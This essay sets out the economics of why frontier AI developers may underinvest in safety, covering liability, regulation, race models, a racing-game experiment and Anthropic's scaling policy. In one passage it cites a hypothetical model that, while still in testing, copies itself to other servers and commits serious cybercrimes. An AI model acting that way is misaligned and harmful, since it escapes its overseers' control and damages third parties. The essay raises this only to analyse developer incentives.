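# Why AI developers may underinvest in safety, and whether regulators and certifiers can correct it

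## Why a developer may spend too little on safety, and what regulators and certifiers can change

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They spend money and time on safety by testing whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, training it to refuse such requests, guarding it against theft and sometimes delaying its release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a government-backed review of the evidence, that most such efforts were voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements.

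Economists have reasons to expect that a company left to itself will spend less on safety than the public would want, even if everyone who works there is conscientious. The company pays for all of its safety work but bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. It may also fall behind a faster rival if it takes the time to be careful. Governments can respond with rules, courts with damages, and independent bodies with checks that show outsiders which developers are careful. People disagree about how well any of this would work for AI, partly because a law can take years to change and new models arrive within months.

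### Three weaknesses in the incentive

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A factory that pollutes a river, for example, has no financial reason to count the losses of fishermen downstream. Similarly, AI software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend is bought by a court, but it can wrong the defendant. A company considering a precaution compares its price with the harm it would prevent to the company, and leaves out the harm to everyone else. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave the anonymous opinion that AI developers' position is one of "privatized profits but socialized harms", and added that each developer's own staff are exposed to the recklessness of all the others.

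Information asymmetry means that the seller knows how safe a product is and the buyer or regulator does not. Buyers who cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one will not pay extra for the safe one, so a developer earns nothing more by spending more on safety. Outsiders also have little chance of assessing a model's safety themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that developers usually don't disclose their training data, that they run internal models more capable than the ones they sell, and that repeating a leading developer's work would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

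The last weakness is that the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter a company that could not pay the damages it would owe. Such a company is called judgment-proof, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard account. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because they can lose no more than they have. For the same reason, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and may spend too little on running it safely.

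In Shavell's notation, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* is the loss if one happens. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. If a company must pay for every accident it causes, is indifferent to risk, and has assets *y* smaller than *L*, it will minimise *x + p(x)y*. The fewer assets it has, the less it spends on care, and below a certain level of assets it spends nothing.

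### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer is considering an extra safety measure that costs $5 million and cuts the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. The accident would cost society $1 billion, of which the developer would bear $50 million in repairs and lost business. The measure would reduce society's expected loss by $20 million (2 per cent of $1 billion), so it is worth its cost to society. But it would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $1 million (2 per cent of $50 million), so the developer declines to spend the $5 million.

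Three things could change its mind.

- Liability. If an accident would cost the developer 250 in all, the measure saves it 2 per cent of 250, which is 5, and breaks even. Above 250 it pays.
- A certificate. If an independent body vouches for the safer model and this brings in at least 4 in extra sales, the 4 and the original 1 cover the cost.
- A mandate. If the law requires the measure, the developer no longer gets to make the comparison.

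A mandate that covers every firm keeps a developer from losing sales to rivals by complying. Suppose a developer takes the measure alone, its release is delayed, and a rival picks up sales that would have earned the developer 10. The measure now costs the developer 15, so the liability needed to justify it rises from 250 to 750, and the certificate has to bring in 14. Society loses little, because most of that 10 has moved from one company to another, though customers lose something by waiting. When all the rivals must take the same measure, the cost to each goes back to 5.

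Each remedy can also fail. If the developer has only 100 to lose, liability of 1,000 counts as 100, and the measure is worth only 2 to the developer. If the developer is rich but victims would win only one case in five, the liability counts as 200 and the measure is worth 4, so the developer still declines. Customers mostly pay for their own safety, so if the people at risk are strangers, a certificate may never bring in the extra 4. A mandate relies on the regulator knowing what the measure does. If the measure cut the risk by 0.2 points instead of 2, society would pay 5 to gain 2.

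The form of the liability rule matters too. Under strict liability a company pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell showed that negligence gives a poor company a stronger incentive to take care, because doing so frees it from liability altogether. Suppose a safety measure costs 5 and cuts the chance of an accident from 3 per cent to 1, and the developer can lose at most 200 in an accident, including 50 in damage to itself. Without the measure, its expected loss is 6 under either rule. With the measure, its expected loss including the price is 7 under strict liability and 5.5 under negligence, so it takes the measure only under negligence. But a court has to know what due care would have been, which is hard for a frontier model, although an agreed standard would help.

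### Customers, courts and regulators

In most industries, companies have three outside reasons to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages, and regulators set rules. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that each looks weaker than usual for AI. Customers can't inspect a large neural network, just as airline passengers can't inspect flight software. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse for a court to attribute to one company, and others may be too big for any company or insurer to cover. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail, companies can move abroad, and slow rules may come too late. Developers may not know how dangerous a model is either, which is a worse problem than information asymmetry because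 then nobody has the information.

Governments can control risk through liability, which makes companies pay damages after harm occurs, or through regulation, which sets rules beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that determine which is better: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the full harm, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, developers' far greater knowledge favours liability, while harm that is enormous or hard to trace favours regulation. In the formal model from *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), neither tool alone reduces risk to the right level, and using both generally does better.

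It is unclear how far frontier developers are judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether they could survive a damages bill of $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. The start-ups looked less able to. Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year, but it was growing fast, and Trout thought the company might be able to cover such a bill by raising more money, provided the accident did not deter investors.

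Trout works for an AI insurance company and had earlier argued that judgment-proofness was the industry's main distortion, so his change of mind deserves some weight. He now thinks the race for market share, overconfident founders, and rivals' ability to copy the results of safety research without paying for it matter more. But he chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, not because it is an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost. A loss many times larger could make even a very rich developer judgment-proof again.

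### What competition adds

Even a developer that would have sensible incentives on its own may spend less on safety once it has rivals. For this to happen, Askell and colleagues argue, developers must be able to move faster by shifting money and staff away from safety, and coming first must be worth more than coming second. One developer then cuts its safety work to move faster, which worsens its rivals' prospects, so they cut theirs too. They all end up in roughly the order they started in, with riskier systems than any of them wanted.

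Companies often get stuck in competition they would all rather stop, and the public sometimes benefits, as when a price war lets customers pay less. Competition does harm when outsiders bear part of the cost of an unsafe product, because it then pushes safety below the level that is best for society. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, lawsuits and market pressure now make drug companies bear more of the cost of an unsafe product.

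They then ask what would make it rational for a developer to stay careful when it and another developer each choose to be careful or to rush. A developer should be careful if that has the higher expected payoff, given how likely it thinks the other is to be careful. Five factors favor being careful: High Trust, Shared Upside, Low Exposure, Low Advantage and Shared Downside. High Trust means the developer is confident that the other will be careful, and the other four are changes to the payoffs. In another example with invented numbers, which illustrates how the factors interact, each developer at first gets 10 if both are careful and 4 if both rush. If only one is careful, it gets 2 and the one that rushes gets 12.

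| Change (each one added to those above it) | Factor | Confidence a developer needs that its rival will be careful |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | No amount is enough |
| Rushing alone pays 9, down from 12 | Low Advantage | More than 2 in 3 |
| Being careful alone pays 3, up from 2 | Low Exposure | More than 1 in 2 |
| Being careful together pays 11, up from 10 | Shared Upside | More than 1 in 3 |
| Rushing together pays 3, down from 4 | Shared Downside | Any chance at all |

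In the top row, trust makes no difference, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still does better by rushing. Once fines or lost customers remove the advantage of rushing while a rival is careful, trust starts to matter, and so does anything that lets one developer see what another is doing. This is a reason to want regulators and auditors together, since penalties change the payoffs and inspections give developers confidence that their rivals are being careful.

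Askell and colleagues cite two American examples of industry self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's inspection body, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible reason is that the Institute has an agreement with the government regulator, which can monitor it and impose real penalties.

All of this assumes that being first is worth at least a moderate amount. It may be worth less, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues say they are analysing pessimistic scenarios, not making a forecast. Their two-way choice is also crude, because real companies can be more or less careful, can cut corners without realising it, and can disagree about whether anyone broke an agreement. But real developers interact repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation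 easier than in a single round.

### The case that developers already have reason enough

Many people would say that this account is too pessimistic. A business that builds its products on an AI model will leave a supplier whose model leaks data or wrecks its software. A bad accident damages a developer's reputation and invites lawsuits and heavier regulation. Many people who work for developers also care what their models do to the world. Askell and colleagues make most of these points, and say that they treat companies as pure profit-seekers only to study a bad case.

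Staff also have unusual leverage. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so researchers can leave to join a rival. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to do so in November 2023, after the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. The threat shows that staff have power, but it is little evidence of whether they would use it for safety.

Some economists in the literature Trout reviews argue that market pressure can largely or fully replace liability when the victims are customers. Firms selling near-identical products may even compete on safety and overspend on it. Trout therefore finds much less evidence of distorted incentives for accidents that harm customers, and for small, frequent accidents, than for catastrophes that harm third parties.

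A developer's incentive to be careful depends heavily on who gets hurt. Trout contrasts a coding assistant that introduces a bug and shuts down a client's systems with a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes. The client in the first case can sue or switch supplier, but in the second there may be no client. Concern for its reputation could still make the developer careful, but in the studies Trout cites, this works less well as competition increases. If most of the expected harm from frontier AI resembles the first case, the optimists are probably right that developers have enough reason to be careful, but most of the worry about frontier models is about harms like the second.

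### What the International AI Safety Report found

Bengio and colleagues cautiously support the market-failure argument. They write that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Their example is a model that produces sexual images of real people without consent, which harms the victims but not the developer. They add that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one, and that countries face a similar choice between caution and keeping up. It remains unclear whether existing liability law is adequate, since responsibility for one harm may be spread over a model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the firm that deployed it and the user.

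The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had put more weight on market structure. Training a model is very expensive, serving one more customer costs little, and a large user base attracts more users. Such markets reward whoever gets ahead early and tend to discourage spending on safety. That edition also suggested that a developer on which hospitals or banks depend might take more risks because it expects that governments could not let it fail.

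The passage on market failures gives no figure for what developers spend on safety or what they ought to spend, so its support for the argument comes mostly from economic reasoning and from other industries. The evidence on remedies is also thin. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which state the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues see limited evidence that voluntary measures work over the long term. They describe the resulting choice as an evidence dilemma, in which a government may lock in rules that do not work if it acts early, or leave people unprotected if it waits for proof.

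### Who does what

Six kinds of body can influence a developer's incentives, and people often confuse them. A legislator, such as a parliament or the US Congress, makes the law and decides who can enforce it. A regulator is a public authority that applies the law by writing detailed rules, demanding information and penalising developers that break the rules.

An auditor examines a developer's models, controls or claims from outside the team responsible for them and reports its findings, which need not include an overall verdict. A certifier issues a formal statement that a product or company meets a specified standard, usually based on an audit by the certifier or someone else. An accreditor decides whether a certifier is competent and independent enough for others to rely on, which doesn't require examining AI models. An insurer agrees to pay for certain losses in return for a premium, so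 it has its own reasons to find out how risky a developer is.

In the worked example, an audit would change the numbers only if a customer, court, insurer or regulator acted on the result. A certificate makes it easier for customers to act because they don't need to understand the tests behind it. A lax certificate can therefore do more damage than a lax audit report that only specialists read.

All of these bodies also have to revise their rules, tests and certificates as the technology changes, and how quickly they can do so is called iteration speed. Bengio and colleagues point out that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years. For instance, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to make a model more capable by using more computing power when it answers,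 which the threshold does not count.

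## What race models and a laboratory experiment show about competition and safety

Askell and colleagues' model of a developer choosing between being careful and rushing shows when the developer might cut its safety work, but not how far it would cut or how much danger would follow. Other researchers have tried to work that out with more detailed models, and two of them paid volunteers to play a racing game against each other. Nobody can rerun the development of AI repeatedly and count the accidents, so most of the numbers in this literature follow from assumptions, and some of the conclusions depend on which assumptions are used.

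### A race decided by skill and corner-cutting

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Later authors still start from this model.

1. Chance gives each team a capability *c*, anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
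3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to a maximum *μ*, and the higher *μ* is, the more skill counts compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a big advantage if *μ* is 1 and a small one if *μ* is 10.

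In this model, a team with no rivals would choose total safety because it would gain nothing from speed, so all of the danger comes from competition.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning is worth *es* more to it than a rival winning. But the team would already have won 1 time in *n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The expected gain, *esε/μ*, equals the expected loss, *ε/n*, when *s = μ/(en)*. If that value exceeds 1, teams choose total safety. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the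 time.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its lead *Δ* over the runner-up. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up would have to set its own just below *s − Δ* to overtake, and winning would then be worth roughly *s − Δ* to it. Staying behind is worth *(1 − e)s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *Δ/e* before the runner-up gains by overtaking. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

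The table gives the average chance of disaster that follows from their formulas when *μ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster throughout the table. In the no-information case, this happens because a team with little chance of winning seldom faces the consequences of its own recklessness. The chance of disaster can fall, however, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent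 with five.

Lower enmity always helps, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how a contract could lower it. Under a windfall clause, each firm promises to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, which in the model has the same effect as reducing enmity. If two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities and pledge half the prize to causes they think fairly well of (a donation enmity of 0.4), the effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625 and the chance of disaster from 67 per cent to 49. The paper also finds that firms have the most to gain from joining when the race is most dangerous. The weakness is that the winner of such a race might not keep its promise, as it might by then be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

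Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their race model are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, may take less care. This need not contradict Askell and colleagues' view that developers will find it easier to stay careful if they can see what their rivals are doing, because that view concerns rivals' precautions rather than their capability. An auditor might calm a race by confirming that a rival is careful, but might speed it up by publishing how close the rival has come. Confirming precautions without revealing capability may be hard, because safety frameworks rely on tests of what a model can do.

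### When a rule would help and when it would waste effort

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when a rule against unsafe development would make developers better off, using a model in which they choose again at every step of the race whether to be safe. Two developers race to complete a number of steps. Safe development has a small cost at each step and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development has no such cost and moves at a higher speed, *v*. Being faster earns a small benefit at each step, and finishing first earns a large prize. But an unsafe developer may suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned. The probability of a setback depends on how often the developer was unsafe, up to a maximum of *p*. A regulator may also catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing for that step.

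Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate a best strategy. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some begin safely and then copy their rival's last move.

If the finish is near and the prize is large, the outcome depends on two thresholds for *p*, the probability that an unsafe developer loses its winnings. An unsafe developer finishes *v* times sooner than a safe one. Payoffs are measured in units of half the prize divided by the number of steps a safe developer needs. Two safe developers get 1 each, and two unsafe developers get *v(1 − p)* each, so everyone is better off if all are safe when *p* is above *1 − 1/v*. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and gets *2v(1 − p)*, while the safe one gets nothing. A developer that thinks it equally likely to meet either kind of rival will therefore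 prefer to be safe only if *p* is above *1 − 1/(3v)*.

When unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

| Chance of a setback | What developers do | What is best for them all | Effect of a rule requiring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Makes them worse off |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Makes them better off |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Nothing changes |

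If the chance of a setback is 60 per cent, for instance, two safe developers each get a payoff of 1, and two unsafe developers each get 0.6. But an unsafe developer with a safe rival gets 1.2, so unsafe behaviour spreads until everyone gets 0.6.

When the race is long, the small benefit at each step matters more than the prize for winning. Safe strategies then take over the population if the chance of a setback or of getting caught is high enough. Han and colleagues conclude that a government should encourage risk-taking in some of these long races, because developers are more careful than is good for them.

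That conclusion, like the top row of the table, depends on measuring welfare as the developers' average payoff. The paper reports that the thresholds stay the same if a setback also hurts the other racers, but the average excludes people outside the race. At a 20 per cent chance of a setback, two unsafe developers get 1.2 each instead of 1. If their accidents harm the public by more than that extra 0.2 per developer, a safety rule would make society better off even though it would lower the developers' payoffs. A regulator would also have to know *p* and *v* early to tell which row of the table applied.

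### Volunteers in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran this kind of game as an online experiment. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose either a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which also paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

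A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had moved unsafely half the time therefore faced a 30 per cent risk.

Under the game's rules, all-out racing left both players much worse off in the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Over a race of average length, two players who were always safe would expect about 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe would expect 61 each in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group.

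Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe moves. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players made unsafe moves 55.8 per cent of the time in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The researchers added a 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model predicted, and its players made unsafe moves 64.0 per cent of the time. That difference is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, and it isn't significant in regressions that allow for players' age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. These results are some evidence against the view that a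 heavier penalty is enough to make racers careful, but players stood to lose only a couple of pounds, so the results are weak evidence of how a company facing bankruptcy would behave.

After both predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. These findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them, because a search through enough patterns will turn up some by chance. The clearest finding is that players responded to their rivals, with the odds of an unsafe move roughly doubling if the rival had just made one. But the effect was much smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

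The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, the one who was behind was more likely to move unsafely next, but this difference was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's opening move (p = 0.048 with the control, p = 0.113 without it). When a player's own last move had been unsafe, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to move unsafely again.

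All the pairs competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone. It also leaves out harm to outsiders, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. It does provide some evidence that people in a race pay more attention to each other than to the danger they face themselves. If so, a regulator would have reason to deal with the first company to cut corners before the others respond.

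### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much faster frontier developers move because they are rivals. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

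When developers go slowly, safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but the world also spends more months living with dangerous systems. Gan's "value of a month" is the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A developer slows down only while this value exceeds a hurdle, and Gan's main contribution is to split that hurdle into parts.

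- A developer would rather have its profits sooner, which adds 0.25 per cent a month.
- It bears only a third of the losses that its own speed imposes on the industry. This is the externality from the previous section again, though here the only victims are the other two developers. It adds 0.50.
- Getting ahead improves its chance of winning the market, which adds 7.5.

A racing developer will therefore accept a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3 per cent. If a rule delayed all three developers equally, only the 0.25 would remain, because none would gain or lose ground on the others.

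| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A share of 0.06 per cent still leaves a developer with substantial computing power, so it is not a complete stop. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, and by the end of the 69 months that share is more than a developer's entire stock at the beginning.

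In Gan's model, removing the contest for the market first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan instead starts by making each developer bear all of the industry's losses from its speed, the chance of catastrophe drops to 33 per cent, and the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that bears a third of the damage is three times as willing to take a risk for any given prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 per cent.

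One developer acting alone achieves much less. If it cuts its capability research to the 0.06 per cent required by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 per cent to 35, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Gan rightly treats this as a small benefit for so large a cut, although the developer is only a third of the industry.

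A legal requirement to do more safety research also has a limited effect in this model. If all three developers must put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75.0 per cent to 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent if they also coordinate their pace. The developers respond to the extra safety by raising their capability research from 50 per cent of computing power to 75 per cent, which leaves none for serving customers. They can do this because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their objective. Real developers have to pay for their computers, so the model probably exaggerates how far they would go to offset a safety requirement.

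Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that the heads of six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each developer gains as much as before from getting ahead, and in the model the race continues at the same pace. Audits can still reduce risk if they lead developers to do more or better safety research. But in the model, when safety research becomes more productive, developers speed up, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. Gan adds that the model can't show how well the accord's monitoring would work. The result on speed follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, under which only a limit on research or a change in the prize can slow developers down.

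### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75 per cent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI. The group offered both figures as judgements. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The 7.5 in the hurdle was therefore fitted to the assumed speed of the race. The 69 months is an output of the model, but it depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan set that rate by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance from 75 per cent to 40. If time brought no new safety knowledge, delay would only add exposure to risk, and neither the racers nor a common rule would slow development.

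Gan reports many variations.

- If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule brings it down to 3.8. The contest then accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 44 per cent on average, so the externality becomes the larger cause.
- If it is below about 11.8 per cent, no contest is needed to explain the assumed speed, because impatience and the externality are enough to push developers past it. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates.
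- If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, the calibration breaks down and no strength of contest produces the assumed race. If it lasts 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84.
- If being early is half as decisive for winning the market, racing takes 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent.

Coordination is slower and safer than racing in all of these cases where the two can be compared, but the sizes of the differences vary far too much to treat 69 months as a forecast.

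The number of competitors matters in Gan's model, as it did in Armstrong and colleagues'. Two developers devote 11 per cent of their computing power to capability, three devote 50 per cent, and four devote as much as the model allows. These figures assume that adding developers does not change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each new developer adds its own hazard, developers may slow down a little as the field grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. According to Gan's summary, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result, that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers increases the share that goes to speed.

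The models differ on whether hiding capabilities makes competition safer. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), study two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. By Gan's account, they find that the firms may race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams are safest when capabilities are hidden. Both results can be right, because the teams in Armstrong's single race have no agreement to police, whereas firms that have agreed to slow down need to know that nobody is secretly pulling ahead.

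Gan goes further and supposes that every developer publishes its capabilities research immediately. No developer can then get ahead, and each one's work speeds up the whole industry, so all of them slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, publication is late and incomplete, and it also reaches foreign rivals. Gan therefore presents this as an ideal case, and it is not advice to publish everything.

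### When competition pushes towards safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which the chance to take business from a rival is a reason to be careful, rather than a reason to hurry as in Gan's model. One provider supplies a model to several competing firms. These might be travel agencies that use it as a chatbot, which sometimes gives customers bad advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes damage the firms' reputations or lead to fines, and both the firms and the provider can pay for extra safety training to reduce them.

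A firm whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Attracting those customers benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole, so firms invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. If five firms sell moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves avoidable mistakes, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for a level of safety about 53 per cent above the level that would maximise joint profit.

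In Tsoy's model, adding competitors lowers the level of safety each firm aims for, because each has less profit to protect. That level still stays above the industry's ideal, and competition between very similar products can raise it again.

The provider may invest too little in safety because it collects only part of the benefit. Its safety work helps every firm, and the firms together might be willing to pay for more of it, but each firm bargains only over its own fee. A moderate minimum safety standard can fix this, whether it applies to the provider's model or to the firms' products. A very strict one could make firms abandon the model or drive the provider out of the market.

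Laufer and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about mild rules. In their model of one provider and one firm, as Tsoy describes it, weak safety regulation can reduce investment in safety. Tsoy doesn't find this effect and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which treats safety costs more simply and doesn't represent competition and bargaining directly. A government can't easily tell which model its market resembles, so it can't safely assume that a weak rule is a harmless first step.

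Tsoy excludes catastrophes and studies ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data. The main results also assume that customers and fines punish the firm that made the error. These restrictions resemble Trout's distinction between accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt third parties, and they are why Tsoy's results don't contradict Gan's.

### What models of this kind can establish

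A model can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, which is useful because a single counterexample can refute the universal claims people often make about AI races. Armstrong and colleagues' model refutes the claim that more information always makes rivals safer, and Han and colleagues' model refutes the claim that a safety rule always leaves developers better off. When two models reach different conclusions, the reason is usually an assumption that could be investigated, such as how much a few months' lead is worth in sales, or how much safer an AI system becomes with another month of work. Measuring those two things would do more than building another model to settle how much developers should slow down.

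Neither the race models nor the experiment can provide the probability of a catastrophe or show that a particular company has reduced its safety efforts because of a rival. Showing the latter requires evidence of what companies have done. The race models probably understate the case for regulation in one respect, because they assume that harm falls only on the racers and not on the public.

They overstate it in another respect, because rules in these models work perfectly or nearly so. Tsoy assumes that a regulator can design a proper audit and back it with large enough fines. Gan's common rule binds everyone, although Gan points out that a developer could improve its chance of winning the market by secretly breaking it. The rules in these models also never go out of date. Gan's would have to hold for 69 months, during which each developer's computing power would grow nearly 3,000-fold. Throughout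 that time, a regulator would have to keep finding and measuring the 0.06 per cent of this power that the developer was allowed to use for capability.

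## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried a milder form of acting alone in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and 11 others have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund. Both work at GovAI, an AI governance institute, but wrote in their own names. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, which makes the policy a good test of whether one developer can bind itself when its rivals are not bound.

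### An if-then promise

Anthropic built the policy from conditional commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away. If the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and release.

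The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the same wording.

The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund report that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version widened the exception considerably, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

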